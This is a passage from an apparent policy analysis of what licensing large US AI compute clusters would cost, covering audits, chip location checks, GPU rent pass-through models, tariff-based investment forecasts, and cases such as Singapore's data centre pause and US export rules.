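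The cost of a licence would depend more on the depth of the audit than on the number of sites. The framework that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, published with other researchers has four levels of assurance. The first is close to today's limited outside testing, while the fourth would be strict enough to support an international treaty. A licence that required only the first level might add very little cost, since several large developers have already agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The higher levels require access to private information and would take up the time of the developer's engineers, but there is no estimate of how much.

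If the licence depended on a clean audit report, a shortage of qualified auditors could delay a cluster, as a shortage of officials would. For the Carnegie site, a week's delay before the chips arrived would cost about $14 million, slightly more than the assumed cost of the audit team.

### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not been smuggled to China. It would not directly apply to a cluster in Texas, but a US licence could use the same checks. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed it in November as one of three chip bills that might join the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control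 bills. If the Chip Security Act is still among them, it could become law soon.

The bill allows three kinds of check: inspections, signed statements from the company, or signals from the chip. For a signal check, a trusted server contacts the chip and times its reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten extra employees. It also expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a mandate as large. The private-sector estimate covers companies that would have to supply information without needing an export licence. It leaves out the location checks, the most expensive part of the bill, when they are a condition of a licence. The office does not count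 those checks as a mandate because nobody has a right to the licence.

Congress may not have had a better figure, since an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have ordered the government to analyse the potential costs of these mechanisms.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

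Software checks would probably be cheap. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes signals from existing chips as a low-cost deterrent but admits that they are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. If the checks cost $100 per GPU, an arbitrary figure, they would add 0.4 cents per GPU-hour over four years at 70% utilisation. For a US cluster at a known address, an inspection might be simpler. A week's work by four officials would cost about $18,000, assuming each costs $240,000 a year.

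The timetable is a bigger risk than the price. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, while major chip design changes usually take two to three years. It cites an IAPS estimate that a firmware update could be ready in as little as six months, but even that would leave no margin for testing or mistakes. If suppliers missed the deadline and had to hold back shipments, buyers would face the same losses as they would from a slow licence.

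A licence could go further and require chips to count their own operations, so that a regulator could verify the size of a training run. Ansari cites a design whose circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area. Even if the circuits raised the price of all computing hardware by 1%, they would add only about two cents per GPU-hour. But nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for the chips to spread widely enough. A regulator that wanted to verify training runs before 2030 would therefore probably have to rely on inspectors and the owner's records.

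## Who would pay, and could GPUs become cheaper for other users?

GPUs could become slightly cheaper for other users if a rule raised the cost of frontier training, but a rule that raised the cost of large facilities would probably make GPUs more expensive after a year or two. In a simple model with a 5% regulatory cost, a small renter's price falls by as much as 3.5% or rises by as much as 2.8%. GPU rents moved by far more than that in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to regulation, and it appears that no one has measured how much of the cost of any compute-cluster rule is passed on to users.

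### How buyers and sellers split a cost

If a rule costs a cloud company $1 per GPU-hour and the company raises its price by 60 cents, pass-through is 60%. The split depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the amount bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. With a demand elasticity of 1, buyers rent 1% fewer GPU-hours when the price rises by 1%. For a small cost on every seller in a competitive market:

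pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The less flexible side of the market bears more of the cost. A company that has already installed its GPUs has very little flexibility, because a chip that is switched off earns nothing and still loses value. Supply elasticity is then close to zero, so the company can pass almost none of the cost on to buyers. Over several years, supply is more elastic because companies can build more or fewer data centres. If the supply elasticity were 4 and the demand elasticity 1, buyers would pay 80% of the cost.

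These elasticities are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured them for GPU rental. Demand may respond less to price than an elasticity of 1 implies. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes demand as relatively inelastic for now, on the grounds that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a chip research firm that also helps AI developers find GPUs to rent.

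### A cost on frontier training

An audit or licence for very large training runs would add to the costs of frontier developers and nobody else. Suppose that these large buyers take 70% of all GPU-hours, that the rule costs them 5% of the rent, and that both they and the smaller buyers have a demand elasticity of 1. Then:

fall in rent = 5% × 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 + supply elasticity)

The numerator is the demand lost at the old rent, because large buyers, who make up 70% of the market, want 5% less. The denominator adds up the responses to a falling rent. Large buyers reverse part of their cut, smaller buyers rent more, and suppliers offer less.

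If supply is fixed, rents fall by 3.5%. Smaller buyers pay that much less per GPU-hour and rent 3.5% more hours. Large buyers pay the 5% but also get the lower rent, so their costs rise by only 1.5%. GPU owners lose 3.5% of their revenue, although the rule places no duty on them. With a supply elasticity of 4, companies respond to lower rents by building less, so rents fall by only 0.7% and large buyers' costs rise by 4.3%.

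The research group in the earlier example rents 20,000 GPU-hours a year for about $67,000. It would save about $2,300 a year with fixed supply, or $470 with a supply elasticity of 4. These estimates may be too high, because frontier developers probably respond less to price than other buyers do. If their demand elasticity were 0.5, rents would fall by 2.7% with fixed supply, or 0.4% with a supply elasticity of 4.

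A 5% cost is also high for this kind of rule. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have cost about 0.003% of a large cluster's budget, which is too little to change GPU rental prices noticeably.

### A cost on large facilities

Requiring a licence to build or run clusters above 10^20 operations per second would raise the cost of supplying GPUs, including those that small users rent, even if the licence's purpose was to oversee frontier training. A university's 20 rented GPUs, for example, might be in a cluster above that threshold.

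Suppose that facilities above the threshold supply 70% of all GPU-hours, and that the rule costs their owners 5% of the rent. With the same demand elasticity of 1:

rise in rent = 5% × 0.7 × supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + 1)

If supply is fixed, rents don't change and the owners pay the whole cost. If the supply elasticity is 4, all customers pay 2.8% more, including customers of smaller facilities, whose owners could charge the higher rent without bearing the extra cost.

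| Modelled rule | Small users' rent if supply is fixed | Small users' rent with a supply elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% cost on frontier training | Falls 3.5% | Falls 0.7% |
| 5% cost on large facilities | No change | Rises 2.8% |

A facility rule would raise rents gradually, as the shortfall in new capacity grew. Suppose the number of GPUs would have doubled in a year, and the rule cuts the additions by a tenth. After that year, there would be 5% fewer GPUs and rents would be about 5% higher than without the rule. Rents could still be lower than before the rule if demand had weakened in the meantime.

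The lag could be longer than a year, since a typical site takes about two years to open and owners would probably finish most of the sites they had already started. Many large customers also have contracts of four or five years at agreed rents. But requiring a licence to switch on finished clusters could affect rents within weeks, because it would hold back chips that customers were about to use.

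### GPU rents in 2026

GPU rents rose steeply for most of the year and began to fall in the autumn. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers that it checks against actual deals. Rents for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring.

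By early November, renting a B200 cost nearly $10 an hour. The figures below come from Ornn's index of completed transactions, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The peak rents are calculated from the reported falls.

| Chip | Peak rent per GPU-hour | Date of peak | Rent on November 23 | Fall |
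|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | about $9.95 | November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | about $7.77 | November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | about $14.30 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

The fall was not uniform. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200's implied rental price had risen back to $9.52 on November 28. The $10 starting rent in the Carnegie model looked generous when the paper came out in June, but it was close to what buyers were paying in November.

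The choice of measure can change the reported price of a GPU more than a regulation would. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, but the median advertised rate was 29% higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A 3.5% effect from a new rule would be very hard to detect in such a market.

One rule on access to compute did take effect in November. It requires a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Like a cost on frontier training, it burdens some buyers and leaves the hardware available to others. It is much stronger than a 5% cost because it can exclude a customer altogether.

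The rule seems to have freed up some GPUs. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that SemiAnalysis found about 300 megawatts of capacity, once rented to foreign customers, available to new tenants. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, that would be about 144,000 GPUs, though some of the capacity may be older chips. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts.

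But the rule probably caused only a small part of that fall. Rents for all three chips in the table peaked before BIS released the rule on November 15. Sellers may have acted early, since Morrison Foerster says lawyers and businesses generally anticipated some of the changes, but other new supply was much larger. An Nvidia programme with several GPU cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts, which it plans to offer for short-term rental. The 300 megawatts freed by the rule are about 8% of the combined total.

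### Memory and packaging

Fixed supply is a fairly realistic assumption for the near term, because chip makers can't quickly produce more. Each AI processor needs large amounts of fast memory, which is joined to it in a manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. It also described shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the type attached directly to AI processors, and of TSMC's capacity to make the most advanced processors.

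CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) forecasts that US companies will still depend on Taiwan for advanced processors and on South Korea for high-bandwidth memory through 2030, even if firms build packaging plants in the US.

A cost on frontier training should help small users more when GPUs are scarce, at least at first. If factories are already producing all they can, a small fall in demand from large developers lowers rents without reducing the number of GPUs. But GPUs need memory, which phone and computer makers also want. If AI companies ordered less, memory manufacturers could gradually shift some production to those buyers. A small AI company might then see little change in its rent, while phones became a bit cheaper.

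The memory shortage could limit how much a facility rule raises rents. If the shortage determines how many GPUs exist, a US licence might change where companies install them without changing the total. The next section examines how much construction might move.

### Could chip makers absorb the cost?

Nvidia's profits leave room for lower prices. CCIA puts Nvidia's gross margin for fiscal 2025 at 75%, so a chip that sold for $100 cost $25 to produce. Nvidia pays for research and other expenses from the remaining $75.

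CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres goes to chips. A 9.3% cut in chip prices would therefore offset a 5% rise in the cost of building a data centre. If Nvidia supplied all the chips, this cut would lower its gross margin from 75% to about 72%. In practice, Nvidia would have to cut its prices by more to offset the whole rise alone, because some of the 54 cents goes to makers of memory and other chips.

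Nvidia has little reason to accept lower margins to offset its customers' legal costs while they are waiting for every chip it can supply. That could change if demand weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November. Chip makers would be more likely to share a new cost in those conditions than during the shortage in the spring.

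GPU owners also have room to absorb costs at present. By the previous section's estimate, a hyperscaler spends about $3 to supply a Blackwell GPU-hour, which sold for more than $9 in November. A cloud company with expensive loans and long contracts at lower rental prices would have less room.

### Is pass-through 60% or 100%?

The best-known estimates come from tariff studies, which assume how much of a tariff is passed on to buyers rather than measuring it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that server makers would pass on 60% to data centre owners. At that rate, a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan would reduce the life-cycle value of their model site by $172 million, and a 5% tariff would reduce it by $43 million. If losses rise in proportion to the share passed on, passing on the full tariff would increase them to about $287 million and $72 million.

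CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that opposes the tariffs, assumes pass-through close to 100%. It multiplies three figures:

78% of spending on computing equipment × 80% of that imported × 25% tariff = 15.6% added to the cost of a data centre

With Carnegie's 60%, the increase would be 9.4%. CCIA bases its higher figure on the small number of suppliers and the lack of US alternatives, which is a good reason to think that buyers are inflexible. But a few suppliers with high margins could also absorb more of a tariff than sellers who barely cover their costs. In textbook models, a seller with market power may pass on half of a cost increase or more than all of it, depending on how buyers respond as the price rises.

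The CSIS brief also treats the tariff as falling entirely on data centre costs. CCIA funded the brief, so it isn't independent support for CCIA's assumption.

All of these figures cover costs only as far as the data centre owner, who must then decide how much to add to the rent. If server makers passed on 60% of a tariff and owners passed on 80% of what reached them, renters would pay 48% of the tariff. Owners would bear the cost of a compute licence directly, so the renters' share would depend only on how much owners passed on.

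The 25% duty that the US imposed on some advanced chips in January 2026 exempts those for US data centres, so it doesn't provide a measurement of pass-through to them. The closest evidence comes from the rise in memory prices. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by significantly more than their component costs rose, so pass-through was above 100% at that step. It gives no exact percentage, and demand for AI servers was rising at the same time.

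The same episode shows how a cost on new facilities can raise rents on old chips. Expensive servers reduced the expected return on new clusters, and some operators delayed or abandoned them. The resulting limit on supply contributed to the rise in H100 rents, even though owners had bought those chips long before. Strong demand also raised rents, so the 38% increase between October and March can't be used to estimate how much a licence would raise them.

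### Would freed GPUs reach small users?

In the model, GPU-hours are interchangeable, but a chip that a frontier developer gives up may not be available to a university or a start-up. Much of the newest capacity is under long contract. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, often for 50 or 100 megawatts each. In early 2026, they also kept older chips off the market by renewing their H100 and H200 contracts. A developer that faced a new cost on training would still owe rent on its GPUs, and would probably use many of them for inference instead.

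GPUs under contract can still reach other users. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups may have rented too much. Anthropic is not renewing its contract with SpaceX for about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate in late November. If SpaceX divides that cluster among many customers, small users could gain directly.

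Tighter regulation could also free up GPUs that would otherwise be used for inference. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says the company wants to rent outside GPUs to run its Grok models so that it can train on all the Colossus 2 capacity it has not rented out. If training became more expensive, SpaceX might run more of Grok on its own cluster and rent fewer outside GPUs. Those GPUs would not need to form one huge cluster, so other customers could use them more easily than a spare training site.

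The newest hardware is awkward to divide. IntuitionLabs (2026) describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 as a single rack-scale system with 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, one rack needs about 158 kilowatts. A university without spare power couldn't install it, even at a large discount. Renting the whole rack at $10 per GPU-hour would cost $6.3 million a year. A cloud company can rent out part of a rack, but it has to manage several customers on a system designed for one large job. Older servers, which usually hold eight GPUs, suit small users better.

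Rents also differ by cluster size. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk saying that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. Musk benefits from high rents for large clusters, since SpaceX owns several. But SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Small users had been paying extra because GPUs were scarce, and most of that premium has disappeared.

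It is less clear who will get the capacity released by the November rule. Parekh expects it may help frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. SemiAnalysis sees an opportunity for newer AI companies, which can now negotiate for blocks of 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027. At $10 per GPU-hour, such a block would cost $1.75 billion a year, so even these companies are far larger than a university group or a typical start-up.

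Many small users also pay for frontier models, whose developers would face the new training cost. Suppose a start-up spends a tenth of its budget on rented GPUs and another tenth on Anthropic's models. Suppose also that the 5% cost applies to all of Anthropic's compute, which equals 48% of its revenue, and that Anthropic passes on the whole increase. The start-up would then pay less for GPUs and more for Anthropic's models.

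| Modelled effect on the start-up's budget | Fixed supply | Supply elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower GPU rent | Saves 0.35% | Saves 0.07% |
| Higher model prices | Costs 0.07% | Costs 0.21% |
| Net effect | Saves 0.28% | Costs 0.14% |

If the start-up spends equally on GPUs and models, it gains only when supply elasticity is below about 1.2. It would therefore probably gain at first and lose later, as suppliers adjusted. A film studio that rents GPUs but buys no frontier models would gain either way, though very little if supply were flexible.

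The table does not account for regulation delaying new models. Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents coincided with or followed major model releases, perhaps because each new model gave customers more reason to rent GPUs. If a rule slowed those releases, rents might fall further than calculated, but part of the saving would come from customers having less useful models to run.

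## Would investment be cancelled or move abroad?

A licence for US clusters could push some investment abroad if it delayed projects by many months, and it could stop some debt-financed projects altogether. A quick review during construction would probably move very little investment. The best-known forecast, that the US would lose about 20% of planned investment, concerns a tariff that adds 15.6% to building costs. It relies on response rates that an industry body assumed. Moving abroad would not avoid every rule, because a government can apply a rule to the chips or to the company that owns them.

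### CCIA's tariff forecast

Tariffs are the closest cost shock anyone has studied. In June 2026, CCIA used the multiplication in the previous section to calculate the 15.6% figure for a 25% tariff on chips and servers. A Commerce Department report due on July 1 will help decide whether data centres stay exempt from the existing, narrower tariff. It was still overdue when The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* appeared.

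CCIA estimated how much investment would be lost to a higher cost by dividing planned US spending among three kinds of investor and assuming how each would respond.

| Investor | Share of planned spending | Share of its spending delayed, moved or cancelled | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers paying from their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| GPU cloud companies and other developers that borrow | 30% | 40% | 12% |
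| Other businesses and data centre landlords | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All investors | 100% | | 20% |

The US would lose about $450 billion of investment between 2026 and 2030 as projects are cancelled, moved abroad or delayed until after 2030. CCIA does not say how much of the total falls under each outcome. Companies that borrow account for 60% of the loss but only 30% of the spending. A cluster that opens in Ireland instead of being cancelled would still add to the world's supply of GPUs.

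CCIA explains its response rates but does not estimate them from data. Its main example is the cancellation of 600 megawatts at the Stargate site in Abilene in March 2026, when financing was already tight and no tariff applied. This shows that large projects can fail for lack of money, but not how many would fail at 15.6%. The Abilene site as a whole still had about four times as much computing power in November 2026 as in December 2025. CCIA also cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delays because of supply shortages. With delays this common, it would be hard to tell which ones a tariff or a licence had caused.

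The Next Web calls the forecast "an advocacy document with a methodology attached", because CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff.

### Why borrowers are more exposed

Hyperscalers can absorb large added costs. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and CCIA notes that a single hyperscaler budgeted $80 billion for 2025. A three-month delay at the Carnegie site costs $178 million, about 0.2% of that $80 billion. If costs rise, a hyperscaler's board can slow the later phases of a project without asking a lender.

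A GPU cloud company has to persuade lenders and outside shareholders to fund each large project. CCIA estimates that shareholders in such projects expect a yearly return of 11% to 19%. Borrowing raises that return when a project does well but also magnifies the effect of higher costs.

Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion and earns $101 million a year after running costs and depreciation. An owner with no debt earns 10.1% on its money. Another owner borrows $700 million at 8% and puts in $300 million of its own. It pays $56 million a year in interest and keeps $45 million, a 15% return on its own money. The table shows what happens to both owners if the cluster costs more but earns no more.

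| Owner | Original cost | 2% more | 15.6% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 10.1% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Borrows 70% of whatever the cluster costs | 15.0% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Can't borrow more than $700 million | 15.0% | 14.1% | 9.9% |

The tariff moves the borrower from the middle of CCIA's range to below it, while a 2% cost leaves the borrower well within it. The inputs are invented, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that the owner passes none of the cost on to customers, though many owners could have passed on part of it at November 2026 GPU rents. Still, the result supports CCIA's view that the same shock could stop a GPU cloud company's project and only trim a hyperscaler's.

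Delay is also worse for a borrower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that debt-financed projects often have to secure their money in advance, so interest builds up while the site earns nothing, and lenders may renegotiate or abandon the deal. In the example, six months' interest on the full loan would be $28 million, or 9% of the owner's stake.

### How CSIS's estimates differ

CSIS, whose brief CCIA funded, uses inputs that imply a much smaller cost. It estimates that chips make up 54% of data centre spending and that the US imports 60% of its chips. For a 25% tariff on chips:

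54% × 60% × 25% = 8.1%

That is about half of CCIA's 15.6%. CCIA's estimate applies the tax to complete servers, not just chips, and assumes a larger share of imports. How investors would respond to the cost adds further uncertainty.

The brief's headline estimate is that a 100% tariff would add $1.44 trillion to the cost of a $2.7 trillion building programme. But that figure applies the tariff to every chip, including the 40% that the brief treats as American. Taxing only imported chips would add about $860 billion, raising the programme's cost by 32% instead of 53%. The brief does not estimate how many projects would be cancelled or moved.

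An earlier CSIS commentary, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, puts the added cost of current and proposed tariffs at $75–100 billion over five years and equates this with 15 to 20 fewer hyperscale facilities. That is $5 billion per facility, which assumes that every dollar of extra cost means a dollar less of building. This would be right if companies had fixed budgets. But the commentary also says hyperscalers may absorb the cost in the short term, in which case they would build just as much and earn less.

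### From a 15.6% tariff to a 2% licence

The 20% loss can't be scaled down to a licence that costs 1% or 2%, as CCIA's own milder cases show. In the mildest, the tariff is 10% and servers are exempt, so building costs rise by only 1.9%. CCIA expects this to reduce GDP by $16 billion a year. Since it treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP, about 3.6% of planned investment would be lost.

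| Method | Investment lost at a 15.6% cost | Investment lost at a 1.9% cost |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's own cases | 20% | 3.6% |
| Straight line from CCIA's main case | 20% | 2.4% |
| Fixed budgets, as in the CSIS commentary | 13.5% | 1.9% |

CCIA's reasoning suggests a lower figure than any of these. It argues that projects fail when their expected return drops below what investors will accept, and few projects are likely to be within 2% of that point. Yet in its estimates, each percentage point of added cost removes more investment in the mildest case (1.9%) than in the main one (1.3%). CCIA doesn't explain the difference, and its estimate of the response to a small cost is probably the least reliable part of its work.

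The percentages also have different bases. The Carnegie model's three-month delay costs 1.8% of life-cycle value, while CCIA's 15.6% tariff cost is a share of construction cost. Measured against the $3.8 billion it takes to build the site, the same delay costs 4.7%. This happens to match the tariff cost in CCIA's scenario where servers are exempt but the rate stays at 25%, for which its figures imply an 8% loss of investment. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a tariff takes cash at the start while a delay mostly postpones profits.

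A site might need a licence only once, whereas its owner pays a tariff every time it replaces imported chips, which is every four years in the Carnegie model. The licences considered here would also apply only above a compute threshold, while a tariff applies to data centres of every size. However, an applicant for a licence may be refused, while an importer that pays the tariff gets its chips. A predictable cost of 1% or 2% would probably change very few of a hyperscaler's decisions. For a GPU cloud company, the earlier example of a lender charging an extra percentage point suggests that the chance of refusal would matter more than the cost.

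### Carnegie's country ranking

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model to rank ten countries by the life-cycle value of the same 100-megawatt site. The United Arab Emirates came first, 3.5% ahead of the US, and Germany came last. The ranking closely follows the time a typical project takes from approval to its first running chips, which is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

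| Scenario | Rank out of ten |
|---|---|
| US, default | 2nd |
| US, nine months faster | 1st |
| US, one year slower | 5th |
| India, default | 5th |
| India, one year faster | 2nd |
| UAE, prolonged regional war | 6th |

With a year's delay, the US drops behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The delay costs the US site $543 million, or about 5.4% of its value, so Finland, Canada and India must all be within 5.4% of the US before any delay, which is close enough for a slow licence to matter. The paper does not give a rank for a three-month delay, which would cost a third as much.

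The model compares new projects, so a fall in the ranking does not mean that companies will leave. An owner that has already started building would lose its progress by moving abroad. If a US project is 12 months into a 24-month schedule and a licence adds six months, it has 18 months to go. Starting again in the UAE would take 22 months, plus the time to find and plan a site. A slow licence would therefore mainly affect projects whose owners had not yet chosen a location, and the loss might take two years or more to show up in the number of US clusters.

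A regional war could also erase the UAE's lead. In the paper's scenario for a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. That puts the UAE 1.7% behind the US, and a longer war puts it 7.8% behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that good data on the war's effects is scarce. A model's average also may not be much help to a company choosing between a slow licence in Texas and a possible missile strike in Abu Dhabi.

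Frontier clusters would be harder to move abroad than a 100-megawatt site, because few countries could soon supply a gigawatt in one place. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana.

Companies also build abroad for reasons outside the model, such as proximity to customers or local rules on where data is stored. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, part of it in data centres, although Germany is last in the ranking. Google has committed €13 billion to Finland, which ranks near the top. *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (ServerNews, 2026) reports President Trump's explanation that Google found US permits too hard to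 get. If he was right, this would be a real case of US rules sending a data centre abroad, but the explanation is his, not Google's.

Faster permits could also offset the delay from a slow licence. Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House. If the bill saved a typical data centre six months and a compute licence delayed it by six, the US would stay roughly where it is in the ranking.

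### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

The best-known case of data centre investment crossing a border is from Singapore to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began accepting applications again in 2022. The pause covered all data centres and was unrelated to AI safety. Johor had almost no data centres in 2019, but by 2024 it had more than a gigawatt of capacity, including projects under construction or planned.

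The timing only partly supports the suggestion that Singapore's pause pushed investment into Malaysia. According to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), approved data centre investment across Malaysia was RM1.25 billion in 2021, the third year of the pause, or 0.4% of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it was RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%. Most of the growth therefore came after Singapore had reopened. Some lag is normal, since large sites take years to plan, and Singapore reopened only slightly.

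Chinese demand is another possible explanation for the investment in Johor. US rules have barred Chinese companies from importing the most advanced chips since 2022, and many have rented them in Southeast Asia instead. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Johor also had cheaper land and power than Singapore, and the worldwide AI boom would have brought some investment there anyway.

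These explanations can all be true. US export controls may have created much of the demand, while Singapore's lack of space helped send it across the strait to Johor. Nobody seems to have separated the effects, so we can't use Johor to estimate what percentage of investment a US licence would move. Moving to Johor was also unusually easy, because a company could build there and still serve customers in Singapore over short cables. A developer leaving Texas has no equivalent next door that is outside US law.

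Malaysia's official totals overstate the data centre capacity that exists. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports a minister's figure of 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the existing capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, which would explain most of the gap. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, even if they later pay a penalty for not using it.

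Singapore now rations new capacity through competitions, which work much like a licence combined with a cap. Operators apply for a share of a fixed amount of power, and the government favours efficient buildings and projects that benefit the economy. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200. Even if one operator had won the whole first round, it would have had slightly less than the 90 megawatts that a Blackwell cluster needs to reach the 10^20 threshold at 16-bit precision.

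The conditions mainly concern energy and economic value, so they are not a model for overseeing AI training. Getting an American licence may now be the bigger obstacle for an operator in Singapore with Chinese customers. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* (2026) describes how data centres could have power, cooling and empty racks ready but still need permission to serve certain customers.

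### Export rules that apply in other countries

US export controls show how a government can regulate clusters outside its territory. The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries. About 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries could have imported the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with further allowances for approved companies.

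A large US cloud company could get a general approval to build abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the US and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies. A company with two million H100 equivalents could therefore have placed 140,000 in the UAE, enough for a single cluster about 1.4 times the threshold speed. Limits like these apply to the whole company, so opening more sites abroad would have used up the allowance rather than avoided the rule.

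In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster says industry and allied governments had protested. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and for those 18 months it was unclear which parts still counted as guidance.

The main limits never applied, so there is no data on how many planned clusters they would have stopped. Two days after BIS dropped the rule, the US and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the campus could power more than two million Blackwell GPUs, far more than the basic national limit would have allowed. But the two governments must have been negotiating for some time, so the rule may have delayed the announcement more than the project. BIS went back to deciding on large exports case by case, sometimes with conditions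 such as matching investment in the US.

The rule on renting compute to Chinese companies, which took effect on November 19, 2026, depends on both the chip and the company renting it. It still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, or if the chip is built into a foreign-made server. It also applies to a data centre that bought its chips for an acceptable purpose and later gave a Chinese customer access.

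The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, though the supplier must report the transaction. A US hyperscaler could therefore still build in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a licence to receive the same GPUs. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

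### What happened to lending in Malaysia

Malaysia also provides some of the only direct evidence of how investors react to licensing risk. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months until the US government clarified its plans. One executive at a local investment bank said that no lender would finance a company once the US had opened an investigation into it.

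This was two days before BIS released the rule. The bankers were anticipating it, but also reacting to a scandal over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian arm. The market value of YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, fell by an eighth that week as investors tried to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. So the stalled loans can't be attributed to licensing alone. The estimate also comes from unnamed bankers rather than loan records.

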